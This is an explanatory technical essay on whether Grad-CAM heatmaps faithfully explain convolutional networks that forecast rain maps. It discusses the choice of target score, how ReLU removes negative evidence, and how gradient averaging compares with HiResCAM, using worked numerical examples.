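# Whether Grad-CAM explanations carry over from image classifiers to networks that forecast whole images

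## What Grad-CAM computes, and how a forecasting network differs from a classifier

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, is a method for explaining the output of a convolutional neural network, which processes images by sliding small filters across them. It produces a heatmap over the input image, and the bright areas should be those the output depended on. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method mainly for image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label. Since 2020, researchers have also applied it to networks whose output is itself an image, such as a rain forecast or a map that labels every pixel of a street scene.

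Renault and Mehrkanoon (2023), in *SAR-UNet*, trained a network that takes an hour of Dutch radar images and predicts a rain map for 30 minutes later. They computed Grad-CAM heatmaps for it, to their knowledge the first use of the method in this kind of forecasting, and presented them as showing which input areas are "responsible for the high values in the output". Stavrou and Mehrkanoon (2026), in *SmaAT-QMix-UNet*, explained a newer network for the same task in the same way. *Deep Learning for Short-Term Precipitation Prediction in Four Major Indian Cities* (2025) describes the warm colours on its heatmaps as regions where the model is "paying the most attention".

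*Benchmarking ConvLSTM for One-Day-Ahead IMDAA Rainfall-Field Prediction across Four Indian Cities* (2026) is more guarded, stating that its heatmaps describe the fitted model and do not identify causal processes in the atmosphere. That caution concerns what the model can tell us about the weather. The question here must be settled first, and it is whether the heatmap correctly describes what the network's forecast depends on.

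### From class activation maps to Grad-CAM

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the local pattern matches the filter and low elsewhere. A classifier passes an image through many such layers and then computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class, such as "cat" or "dog". A final function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities.

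Grad-CAM grew out of a simpler technique, class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, built for classifiers with one particular ending. In these networks the last convolutional layer produces feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on, each with N positions. The network averages each map to a single number, multiplies that number by a learned weight wₖ for the class, and adds up the results:

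y = Σₖ wₖ · (1/N) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i,j)

Swapping the order of the two sums gives

y = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ [ Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i,j) ]

The bracket holds one value for each position, and those values form the class activation map. Zhou and colleagues set the bias term to zero, so the average of the values is exactly the class score, and each position's share of the score can be calculated directly. Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph shows which regions contributed to the score. The method requires the network to end in a particular way, so Zhou and colleagues had to cut the final layers off existing networks and retrain them. In most cases, this lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points.

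Grad-CAM removes that requirement by replacing the learned weights with gradients. The gradient of the score y with respect to one feature-map value is the rate at which y would change if that value rose slightly and the other values in the layer stayed put. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains networks, computes all these gradients in one backward pass, here with the network's own weights left alone. For each feature map, Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the N positions:

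αₖ = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j)

It then adds up the feature maps with these averages as weights:

heatmap = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ )

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose a layer has two 2×2 feature maps. A₁ has a 4 in its top-left cell, A₂ has a 2 in its bottom-right cell, and all other cells are zero. If the gradients for A₁ average 0.5 and those for A₂ average −1, the weighted sum is 2 at top left and −2 at bottom right. ReLU sets the −2 to zero, so only the top-left cell is bright in the heatmap.

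The last step is upsampling, which interpolates the heatmap to the size of the input. For VGG-16, a standard classifier of the time, the heatmap has only 14 × 14 cells before this step. The smooth contours in published heatmaps come from the interpolation and carry no fine detail.

Selvaraju and colleagues justify the ReLU by arguing that classes compete, so negative values probably belong to some other object in the picture. Their tests on classifiers support this. When they used the heatmaps to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs, removing the ReLU raised the error rate from 59.65% to 74.98%.

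In a network with the CAM ending, every gradient in map k equals wₖ/N, so averaging the gradients loses no information. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM heatmap therefore equals the CAM map up to a constant factor. In other networks, the gradients can differ within a map, and averaging discards those differences. The exact link between heatmap and score then no longer holds in general.

Grad-CAM is conventionally applied to the last convolutional layer, which Selvaraju and colleagues expected to offer the best compromise between representing what is in the image and where it is. Filters in that layer respond to object parts, whereas early filters respond to edges and textures. The layer also keeps the spatial arrangement, which is lost in the fully connected layers that often follow it. When they computed heatmaps for "tiger cat" from earlier layers, the heatmaps got steadily worse at locating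 the cat, which they attribute partly to the smaller receptive fields of those layers. A unit's receptive field is the part of the input image that can affect its value.

In the formula, y can be something other than a class score. Zhou and colleagues remark that CAM also works for regression, where a network predicts a quantity. Selvaraju and colleagues allow any differentiable output and try the method on image captions and on answers to questions about pictures. So Grad-CAM will always return a result for a rain map. Whether that result can be interpreted as it is for a classifier depends on what justifies that interpretation for classifiers.

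### What the original evaluation tested

The best-known evidence for Grad-CAM comes from two studies with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In one, Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs containing exactly two kinds of object, made a visualisation for one of them, and asked 43 workers which object it depicted. They answered correctly in 61.23% of cases, compared with 44.44% for an older method, guided backpropagation. In the other, 54 workers compared visualisations from two classifiers, AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16, on images that both had classified correctly. The workers rated VGG-16 more reliable by an average of 1.27 points on a scale from −2 to +2, compared with 1.00 for guided backpropagation.

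Both studies used Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the upsampled heatmap by the pixel-level map from guided backpropagation. Neither tested the plain heatmap that the forecasting papers show.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They wrote about language models, but the distinction applies to any heatmap. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Better user performance with an explanation doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users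 would learn when to trust the model, but the highlighting would not reflect its reasoning. Similarly, the AlexNet and VGG-16 study shows that the pictures carry information about which model is better, but leaves open whether either picture marks what its model relied on.

Selvaraju and colleagues knew the difference and ran a separate check. They masked patches of an image one at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the result with the heatmap. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that masking and the heatmap put the regions in the same order, and 0 that the orders were unrelated. Grad-CAM scored highest, but 0.254 is weak agreement, so the result supports the claim that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the other two methods much better than it supports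 the claim that Grad-CAM is faithful.

The Grad-CAM paper's most persuasive example is a classifier trained to tell doctors from nurses. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hair, which suggested that the network had learned to sort by gender. The training pictures turned out to be skewed, with men making up 78% of the doctors and women 93% of the nurses. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. Balancing such skewed data might well have helped whatever the heatmaps had shown, but acting on a guess drawn from them is still closer to a test of faithfulness than a rating is.

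Ten years on, measuring faithfulness is still an open problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and results can vary between tasks and models. Because of this kind of variation, Jacovi and Goldberg recommended assessing how faithful a method is for a given model, task and range of inputs, instead of seeking a single yes or no. On that view, good results on photographs of cats do not show that a method will be faithful on radar maps.

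### A network that returns a rain map

Most of the forecasting networks in question descend from the U-Net, which Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) designed to label every pixel in microscope images. Its first half, the encoder, alternates convolutions with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. Each pooling step halves the width and height of the feature maps, and the next convolutions double the number of maps. After four such steps, the maps reach their lowest resolution, in the bottleneck. The decoder then enlarges them level by level.

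Enlarging the coarse features alone would give a blurred result, because pooling has discarded exact positions. So at each level a skip connection carries the encoder's features of the same resolution to the decoder, which combines them with the enlarged coarse features. This adds precise location to the context that the coarse features supply. Finally, a 1 × 1 convolution computes each output pixel as a weighted sum of the feature values at that pixel.

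*SmaAt-UNet* (Trebing, Stańczyk and Mehrkanoon, 2020) adapted this design to nowcasting, or forecasting the weather from minutes to about six hours ahead. The data are about 420,000 rain maps from two Dutch radars, one every five minutes from 2016 to 2019. The network takes twelve consecutive maps, stacked as channels like the red, green and blue of a colour photograph. It returns one map of 288 × 288 pixels for 30 minutes after the last input. Each pixel covers one square kilometre. In the version by Stavrou and Mehrkanoon, the bottleneck grid is 18 × 18, so each cell covers a square 16 km on a side.

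Training minimises the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between forecast and observed rain, averaged over all pixels. Each output pixel is an amount of rain, so the network has no classes or logits.

### What the classifier supplied

Unlike a classifier, a rain-forecasting U-Net does not have a single score for Grad-CAM to explain, a natural layer to compute from, or evidence that lies in the same place as the object being predicted.

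Grad-CAM needs a single score, but a forecasting network outputs a whole image, and a rain map of 288 × 288 pixels contains 82,944 numbers. Segmentation networks present the same difficulty because they produce a logit for every class at every pixel. Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, solved it by summing the logits over a chosen set of pixels. In a forecast, somebody has to choose both the pixels and the quantity, and a different choice makes the heatmap explain something different about the model. There is also less reason to apply the ReLU, which removes negative values from the heatmap. In a classifier, a negative value probably belongs to an object of another class, but rain has no competing class, and a region that lowers the forecast may be as much a part of the explanation as one that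 raises it.

In a typical classifier, resolution falls toward the output, so the last convolutional layer is both the most abstract and the closest to the score. In a U-Net, different layers have these two properties. The bottleneck is the coarsest layer and sits in the middle, while the last decoder layer is at full resolution next to the output. Skip connections also carry information around the bottleneck. Vinogradova and colleagues generally found bottleneck layers more informative than late decoder layers. Renault and Mehrkanoon computed heatmaps at every level, which avoids choosing one layer but produces several different heatmaps for each forecast.

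The third difference, which matters most for reading the heatmap, is that the evidence for a forecast can lie far from the pixel being forecast. In a classifier, the evidence for a cat is usually the cat, and evaluations of Grad-CAM rely on this. In the "pointing game", a heatmap scores a hit when its brightest point falls on the annotated object. Selvaraju and colleagues report 70.58% for Grad-CAM in their version of it, against 60.30% for a competing method. Rain, however, moves between the input and the forecast. In *MetNet*, Sønderby, Espeholt and colleagues (2020) designed their forecasting network around an average displacement of about 1 km per minute. At that speed, rain that falls on a pixel half an hour from now is 30 pixels away in the latest radar image, or nearly two bottleneck cells. For its successor, in *Skillful Twelve Hour Precipitation Forecasts using Large Context Neural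 Networks*, Espeholt, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) allowed between 64 and 85 km of surrounding context for each hour of lead time. Distant input also affects accuracy. When Sønderby and colleagues cut the width of the input from 1,024 to 512 km, forecasts stayed about as good up to 150 minutes ahead and then grew progressively worse.

The architecture determines how far away the evidence *can* lie, because anything outside a unit's receptive field has no effect on its value, as Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) explain in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Loos, Pardasani and Awasthi (2024), in *Demystifying the Effect of Receptive Field Size in U-Net Models*, calculated the receptive field of one output pixel for ten U-Nets with different depths and filter sizes, and got widths from 54 to 570 pixels. The network with the original U-Net's channel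 counts had a field 204 pixels wide. On a radar map with 1 km pixels, that field reaches about 100 km in each direction, which is ample for half an hour of movement. The smallest reaches 27 km and would just miss rain arriving from 30 km away.

These are upper limits. Luo and colleagues show that influence within the field falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve. They also show that in a plain stack of n convolutional layers, the region with real influence widens only with √n, while the theoretical field widens with n. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025) makes the same point about a network for reconstructing medical images. At that network's shallowest setting, the theoretical field is 49 × 49 pixels, but the region with real influence is significantly smaller.

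So a faithful heatmap for rain over one town should often be bright upwind of the town, within the area the network can draw on. This is hard to see in practice. Trebing and colleagues trained on samples in which at least half the pixels of the target map contain rain, and both later Dutch studies kept that threshold. The rain used to make the forecast and the rain being forecast can therefore cover much of the same ground. A heatmap that lies over the rain will look right to most viewers, whichever of the two it marks.

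## Choosing the number to explain when the output is an image

Backpropagation starts from one number, but each pixel of a forecast changes at its own rate when a feature-map value changes. The gradient of the forecast is therefore a table, called a Jacobian, with one row per output pixel. One backward pass computes a single row or a weighted sum of rows, depending on the choice of target score, the single number to explain.

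Papers can leave this number unspecified even when the network outputs only a few values. *Uncovering the Background-Induced bias in RGB based 6-DoF Object Pose Estimation* (Govi, Sapienza and colleagues, 2023) adapts Grad-CAM to a network that estimates the orientation of an object in a photograph as a rotation vector with three components. The paper's formula takes the gradient of the whole vector without specifying how to combine the components into one number.

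### Summing over a region

Vinogradova and colleagues gave the definition that most later work starts from. They call their method Seg-Grad-CAM, and it replaces the classifier's single logit with

y = Σ y_c(i,j), summed over the pixels (i,j) in M

where y_c(i,j) is the logit for class c at one pixel and M, the target region, is any set of output pixels. The rest of Grad-CAM stays as it was. M can be one pixel, the pixels of one object, or the whole image.

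Vinogradova and colleagues illustrate both extremes on street scenes. For a single pixel of the class "flat", the heatmap mostly marked similar pixels of the same class. For "sky", with M covering the whole image, the heatmap was brightest on a tree. They suggest that the tree may be highly informative for predicting sky. That may be right, but they judged the heatmaps by eye and left quantitative tests to future work.

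The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so before the ReLU, the heatmap for a region is the sum of its pixels' heatmaps. A whole-image heatmap of a Dutch rain forecast therefore combines 82,944 separate explanations. Each pixel's gradient has the same weight in this sum, so a pixel with 0.1 mm of rain counts as much as one with 10 mm, even though it adds almost nothing to the total rainfall.

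Small changes to the method can remove that equality. In its MATLAB documentation, MathWorks suggests summing softmax scores, whereas Vinogradova and colleagues sum logits. The slope of a softmax probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a pixel where the prediction is uncertain (p = 0.5) and about 0.01 where it is nearly certain (p = 0.99). With softmax scores, the uncertain pixel therefore counts about 25 times as much as the nearly certain one.

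In regression, the predicted quantity takes the place of the logit. *Data-Driven Insights into Jet Turbulence* (2025) extends the sum over M to flow prediction in this way, and *Self-explainable Operator Learning for Discovering Spatial Patterns in Functional Data* (2026) sums all 36 × 36 outputs of a fluid-flow network. *Benchmarking ConvLSTM for One-Day-Ahead IMDAA Rainfall-Field Prediction across Four Indian Cities* uses the mean predicted rainfall over a city's grid of 9 to 42 cells. For a fixed region, the sum and the mean produce the same picture because they differ only by a constant factor, which disappears when the heatmap is rescaled for display.

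The choice of units matters more. The Indian networks learn to predict log(1 + P), where P is the day's rainfall in millimetres, and the researchers convert the result back before scoring it. "Mean predicted rainfall" could therefore be an average of the logarithms or of the millimetres. Averaging the logarithms weights every cell equally, while averaging the millimetres weights each cell by 1 + P, the slope of the conversion, so a cell with 20 mm counts 21 times as much as a dry one.

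### Turning rain into a class

Renault and Mehrkanoon instead marked every output pixel of their Dutch network as "rain" if it was above 0.5 mm per hour and "no rain" otherwise, then treated the forecast as a two-class segmentation. Reulen and Mehrkanoon (2024) did the same in *GA-SmaAt-GNet* for a network aimed at extreme rain.

A hard cut like this has no usable gradient. If the forecast for four pixels is 0.2, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.0 mm per hour, three of them exceed the threshold of 0.5, so the count of rainy pixels is 3. If a slight increase in some feature-map value raises each forecast by 0.01, the count is still 3, so its gradient is zero. The count changes only when a pixel crosses the threshold, where it jumps and has no gradient. With the count as the target score, Grad-CAM would give every feature map a weight of zero, and the heatmap would be blank.

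The published heatmaps are not blank. The likeliest explanation is that the threshold only selected the pixels, and that the gradient came from the raw forecast:

y = Σ ŷ(i,j), summed over the pixels where ŷ(i,j) > 0.5

Here ŷ(i,j) is the predicted rain at pixel (i,j). In the example, the score is 5.0, and it rises to 5.03 when the forecast at each of the three selected pixels increases by 0.01.

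However, neither paper prints a formula, and the wording is ambiguous. Renault and Mehrkanoon describe heatmaps "for the rain class on the entire image" in their text, which could mean that M is the whole map. Their captions refer to all pixels predicted with rain, which could mean that M is only the rainy part. Since nearly dry pixels carry full weight in the gradient, these two targets could produce noticeably different heatmaps from the same forecast. Readers would have to check the paper's code on GitHub to confirm which target it uses.

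Reulen and Mehrkanoon's network returns twelve maps, one for every five minutes of the coming hour, which complicates the choice of score. To measure accuracy, they add up the twelve maps and apply the threshold to the hourly total, and they write that they binarised the output for Grad-CAM in the same way. This determines which pixels count as rainy, but not whether the score then adds up the rain in all twelve maps. If it does, the heatmap combines evidence for rain five minutes ahead with evidence for rain an hour ahead. With rain moving at the typical speed of 1 km per minute and pixels 2.4 km wide, that evidence lies about 2 pixels away for the five-minute forecast and 25 pixels away for the one-hour forecast, on a map 64 pixels across.

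A heatmap computed from a thresholded sum only partly explains why the model predicts rain. The set of selected pixels stays fixed while the gradient is computed, so the heatmap shows what would increase the predicted amount where the model already predicts rain. It ignores pixels just below the threshold, such as one at 0.49 mm per hour. It also ignores any storm the model missed, which may well be the case a forecaster most wants explained.

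The threshold also determines which rain the explanation covers. Reulen and Mehrkanoon define extreme rain as more than 20 mm in an hour, but a threshold of 0.5 mm includes drizzle, and with equal weights a wide area of drizzle can outweigh a small area of intense rain. Raising the threshold to 20 mm would fit their subject better but might leave nothing to explain. They suggest that training on mean squared error smooths away heavy rain, and at 20 mm the older SmaAt-UNet did worse than repeating the last radar image.

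The same issue comes up in van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon's *Temporal Context Conditioning for Seasonality-Aware Precipitation Nowcasting of High-Intensity Rainfall* (2026). They gave SmaAt-UNet the time of day and year, then used layer conductance, another gradient-based method, to check whether the network used the added layers. They computed it for predictions above 0.5 mm per hour and concluded that the network did use them. But at that threshold the addition barely changed the critical success index (correctly predicted rain pixels divided by all pixels with predicted or observed rain), which went from 0.594 to 0.597. Above 10 mm per hour, the index rose from 0.059 to 0.103. Computing layer conductance only for heavy rain would bear more directly on the improvement they report.

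### Why a total ignores position

In a row of four pixels running from west to east, one forecast might put 6 mm of rain on the westernmost pixel and none elsewhere, while another puts all 6 mm on the easternmost. A whole-image sum gives both forecasts the same score, 6 mm, even though only the second predicts rain that afternoon for a town at the eastern end.

Two forecasts with equal scores can still have different heatmaps, because the feature maps behind them will differ. The problem arises in the gradient. Suppose that raising one feature-map value by a unit adds 1 mm to every pixel, while raising another moves 2 mm from the second pixel to the third. The table shows how much each increase would change four possible target scores.

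| Target score | Feature that adds rain everywhere | Feature that moves rain east |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all four pixels | 4 | 0 |
| Mean of all four pixels | 1 | 0 |
| Third pixel only | 1 | 2 |
| Third pixel minus second | 0 | 4 |

If the score is the sum or the mean, the feature that moves the storm gets no weight and doesn't appear in the heatmap. In practice the weight would probably be small rather than zero, because real features will rarely cancel exactly and some rain crosses the border of the map. But much of the purpose of a short-range forecast is to predict where existing rain will go, and a total is close to the worst available score for studying that.

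Selecting pixels with a threshold helps only a little. The score still doesn't change when rain moves between two selected pixels. If rain moves from a selected pixel to an unselected one, the score falls as if the rain had disappeared, because it includes only selected pixels.

*Benchmarking ConvLSTM* shows how the target can leave out what a study is meant to examine. According to its introduction, a model may get the average rainfall right while smoothing out the differences between cells. The study therefore measures the error in the domain mean separately from the error in the spatial anomalies, which are what remains after subtracting each day's mean. ConvLSTM, the study's main subject, had the lowest anomaly error only in Mumbai, although it processes a sequence of maps with convolutions and so might be expected to do well on spatial patterns. A simpler network without convolutions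 had the lowest error in the domain mean in three of the four cities.

However, the Grad-CAM target is the domain mean. The anomalies sum to zero by construction, so changing them cannot alter the mean. The heatmap therefore explains only the average amount of rain, not the spatial pattern that was the reason for using convolutions.

### What happens to evidence for less rain

A region that lowers the forecast might be a dry gap behind a front, or the back edge of a shower that will soon have passed. The ReLU sets such a region's negative value to zero, so the region looks the same as one with no influence.

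Grad-CAM's ReLU could remove the most important part of the heatmap. Font-Clos, Zanchi and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the failure of two-dimensional silica glasses*, trained a network to predict how far a simulated sheet of glass would stretch before breaking. A weak spot should lower the prediction, so its value in the weighted sum could easily be negative. They replaced the ReLU with an absolute value. In samples with little disorder, the resulting heatmaps were bright where the fracture later began, although the network was trained to predict only the breaking strain, not the location. With the ReLU, that spot might have vanished, but the published maps can't confirm this because the absolute value hides the sign.

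Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, use networks that predict how authentic people will find an AI-generated image, on a scale from 0 to 100. They keep the negative values in the weighted sum, and colour regions that raise the predicted rating red and regions that lower it blue.

Govi and colleagues discard the sign because, in their task, the output is a rotation angle between −π and π, and a negative gradient only means that the object turns the other way. Positive and negative values also cancel earlier, when Grad-CAM averages the gradients within a feature map. To avoid this, they instead weight each map by the L2 norm of its gradients (the square root of the sum of their squares). They then add up the absolute values of the weighted maps.

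The worked example from the previous section shows how these versions differ. It had one feature map with a 4 at top left and an average gradient of 0.5, and another with a 2 at bottom right and an average gradient of −1. We assume that the gradient is the same at every position within each of these maps. We then add a third map with a 3 at top right and gradients of 1, 1, −1 and −1, which average zero.

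| Version | Top left | Bottom right | Top right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Grad-CAM, with ReLU | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign kept (Re Depaolini and Hasson) | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Absolute value of the sum (Font-Clos and colleagues) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| L2 norm (Govi and colleagues) | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Only the L2 norm reveals the added map. Its drawback is that any map with large gradients appears bright wherever it is active, whether those gradients push the prediction up, down or both ways at once. For the toy ape in their dataset, Govi and colleagues found bright areas on the toy and on the printed markers around it. When they covered the markers with black squares, the share of correct poses fell from 88% to 2%. So the network depended on the surroundings, although a standard heatmap might have highlighted the markers too.

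For rain, keeping the sign seems better. More rain and less rain are different answers to a forecaster, unlike a clockwise and an anticlockwise turn, and a signed map takes no extra computation. But signed maps need careful interpretation in networks whose feature maps can be negative. In Renault and Mehrkanoon's network, each block adds the output of a plain 1 × 1 convolution, which can take either sign. A negative feature value times a negative weight is positive, so a red area may mark the reverse of the pattern the feature responds to.

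### Scores that match a forecaster's question

The simplest improvement is to explain the forecast at one location, such as a small block of pixels over a town. This keeps the information about movement that a total cancels out. It also makes the heatmap easier to check, since we can use the wind to work out roughly where the evidence should lie. We can also explain the forecast for a dry town, where a signed heatmap might show what keeps it low.

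Even an explanation for one pixel may not be local, because M affects only the weights, and the feature maps being weighted still cover the whole image. Vinogradova and colleagues point out that the heatmap for a single pixel can extend beyond that pixel's receptive field, into areas that cannot have affected its value. They propose removing those areas from the heatmap.

Lead time should be treated the same way as location. *RainPro-8* (2025) describes a network that forecasts rainfall probabilities up to eight hours ahead, and breaks down the importance of its inputs by lead time. It uses integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real input and multiplies the average by the difference between those inputs. It pools the results over space, so it shows which inputs matter for a given lead time, but not which places matter.

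A score for the edge of a storm can be built by replacing the hard rain/no-rain cut at 0.5 mm per hour with a steep S-shaped curve, for example 1/(1 + e^(−(ŷ − 0.5)/0.1)), and summing the results over the pixels. This gives a smooth count of rainy pixels that, unlike the hard count, has a gradient. The slope of the curve is 2.5 at 0.5 mm per hour, about 0.18 at 0.9 and practically zero at 3. Nearly all the gradient comes from pixels close to the threshold, so the heatmap would relate to why the rain area extends as far as it does and very little to why the rain is heavy in the middle.

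For a single pixel, explaining the forecast error adds little to explaining the forecast. If o is the observed rain, the squared error is (ŷ − o)², and its gradient is 2(ŷ − o) times the gradient of ŷ. Before the ReLU, the error heatmap is therefore the forecast heatmap multiplied by a constant. The constant is negative if the model predicted too little rain, which swaps red and blue. Over a larger region, the error score is more useful because it weights each pixel in proportion to its error and includes storms that a threshold on the forecast leaves out.

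The difference between two forecasts is more promising when a network predicts several lead times at once. Subtracting the 30-minute forecast from the 60-minute forecast at the same place gives a score for the predicted increase in rain there. Both forecasts come from the same input and feature maps, so before the ReLU, the heatmap for this score is the 60-minute heatmap minus the 30-minute one. Subtracting the latest radar image from a forecast does not change the heatmap, because that image is held constant when the gradient is taken with respect to the feature maps.

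Sunil, Rashid and colleagues (2026) built a network for Mumbai that predicts twelve radar maps up to 90 minutes ahead, described in *Physics-Based Deep Spatiotemporal Hyperlocal Radar Nowcasting with a Multi-Variable U-Net*. They want to know whether it responds to converging winds and other signs that precede storm growth. The increase in predicted rain between an early and a late map, over the area where new storms appear, would suit that question much better than total predicted rain, which would mix growth with rain that was already falling. Some of the increase would still come from old rain drifting in, so the area would have to follow the moving storm.

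## What averaging the gradients does to location

A target score for one town is useful only if the heatmap shows where the evidence for that town's forecast lies. Grad-CAM is poorly suited to this because it averages the gradients across each feature map into a single weight. A feature may matter in one place and not in another, but after averaging it has the same weight in both.

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) showed that Grad-CAM can highlight places that did not raise the score. Averaging the gradients gives each feature map a single weight, so the weighted map is a scaled copy of the original, with the signs flipped if the weight is negative. It is strongest wherever the feature is strongest, even if the later layers did not use the feature there.

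### Giving each position its own weight

Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each feature-map value by its own gradient and adds up the products at each position:

heatmap(i,j) = Σₖ Aₖ(i,j) · ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j)

As in Grad-CAM, a ReLU usually follows. This elementwise weighting comes with a proof for networks in which the last convolutional layer feeds one fully connected layer. Such a layer has a separate weight for every position in every feature map, so the score is

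y = b + Σₖ Σᵢⱼ wₖ(i,j) · Aₖ(i,j)

where b is a constant, the bias. The gradient with respect to Aₖ(i,j) is simply wₖ(i,j). Before the ReLU, the HiResCAM value at a position is therefore exactly what that position adds to the score, and the values over all positions sum to y − b.

Grad-CAM replaces the separate weights at each position with their average, so its heatmap can highlight positions that lowered the score. Suppose a feature map has two positions with values 2 and 4, and the weights there are 3 and −1. The first position adds 6 to the score and the second subtracts 4. The average weight is 1, so Grad-CAM gives 2 and 4, making the second position brighter even though it lowered the score.

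LayerCAM also weights each position separately, but according to *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), it applies the ReLU to the gradients before multiplying them by the feature values. If one feature adds 3 at some position and another subtracts 2, HiResCAM gives 1 there, while LayerCAM gives 3 (assuming the feature values are positive). Of the two methods, only HiResCAM produces values that sum to the score, and only before its own ReLU. *On Thin Ice* (2025) uses both methods on a network that finds animals in aerial photographs, where the animals are often small and a coarse heatmap would be little help.

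### Why many classifiers hide the problem

HiResCAM and Grad-CAM produce identical heatmaps at the last convolutional layer when a network averages each feature map before its final layer, as CAM requires, because the gradients within a map are then all equal. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, three widely used classifier families, as having this design. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) finds the two heatmaps strikingly similar for a classifier of malware files converted to images, and suggests that they would differ more at intermediate layers.

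Draelos and Carin compared the methods on versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 in which the last convolutional layer feeds directly into one fully connected layer, a design that lets the methods differ. Using photographs of 20 kinds of object, they measured the distance between each heatmap and the locations the network had used. The average distance for Grad-CAM ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the object and network. For HiResCAM it was always zero, which the proof already guarantees, because in these networks the HiResCAM map defines the locations used.

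They also showed 250 pairs of heatmaps to 42 workers on Mechanical Turk. For most objects, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object, so the Grad-CAM heatmap was often more plausible than the HiResCAM one despite being less faithful. With dogs, for example, the workers called the Grad-CAM highlight bigger 71% of the time and the HiResCAM highlight 14% of the time.

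Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, devised a test that does not rely on HiResCAM for the correct answer. They trained a version of VGG-16 that could not use the bottom of the image, by fixing at zero all the weights from the lowest 9 of the 14 rows in its last feature maps. The cells just above those rows still take in some of the image below them, so only the bottom 24% of the image had no influence at all. They then made two sets of 100 images, with each image showing one animal in the part the network could use and another of the same kind in the part with no influence.

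A faithful heatmap would be blank in the dead zone. For each heatmap, Taimeskhanov and colleagues divided the L2 norm in the dead zone by the L2 norm over the whole image. For Grad-CAM, the ratio averaged 0.227 and 0.216 on the two sets. For HiResCAM it was exactly zero, because the gradient is zero in the dead zone and so is its product with the activations. This result doesn't depend on the proof, which wouldn't cover this case because the network ends in three fully connected layers.

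However, HiResCAM left the bottom 61% of the image blank, including a large area that the network could use. That area affected the score through cells higher up, and upsampling shows each cell's value at the cell's own position, not across the whole input area that feeds into it. Elementwise weighting removes the false highlights that averaging causes, but a blank area on the heatmap may still have influenced the output.

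### A strip of eight pixels

The problem gets worse when the output is an image. A classifier's score usually depends on most of the picture, whereas a forecast for one pixel depends only on that pixel's receptive field. Every gradient outside that field is zero. Grad-CAM includes those zeros in the average, then applies the resulting weight to the whole feature map, even where the gradient was zero. A heatmap for one pixel can therefore extend beyond that pixel's receptive field, as Vinogradova and colleagues noticed.

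In a simple example, a strip of eight pixels has 4 mm of rain at pixel 2 and 2 mm at pixel 6. A network forecasts the next map by moving all rain one pixel to the right, so it predicts 4 mm at pixel 3 and 2 mm at pixel 7. We compute the heatmap from an input-side feature map that is a copy of the current rain.

To explain output pixel 3, Grad-CAM takes the gradient of its forecast, which is 1 at input pixel 2 and 0 at the other seven, and averages it to 1/8. It then multiplies the whole feature map by 1/8, giving 0.5 at pixel 2 and 0.25 at pixel 6, although pixel 6 had no influence on the forecast. Elementwise weighting correctly gives 4 at pixel 2 and 0 at pixel 6. The table shows the results for three other targets.

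| Target | Forecast (mm) | Grad-CAM at pixels 2 and 6 | Elementwise at pixels 2 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output pixel 3 | 4 | 0.5 and 0.25 | 4 and 0 |
| Output pixel 7 | 2 | 0.5 and 0.25 | 0 and 2 |
| Output pixel 5 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.25 | 0 and 0 |
| Sum of all eight | 6 | 3.5 and 1.75 | 4 and 2 |

Once rescaled for display, the Grad-CAM heatmap is the same for all four targets. For output pixel 7, it is brightest over a shower that did not affect the forecast, and only half as bright over the one that did. A real layer has many feature maps, so changing the target can change the weight each map gets, but it cannot give one part of a map more weight than another.

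Vinogradova and colleagues suggest cutting the heatmap down to the relevant area. This would work on the strip, where the receptive field is a single pixel, but it would help much less with a U-Net. A U-Net with the original channel counts has a receptive field 204 pixels wide, which covers half of a 288 × 288 radar map when the target is in the middle. Any false highlights inside that half would remain.

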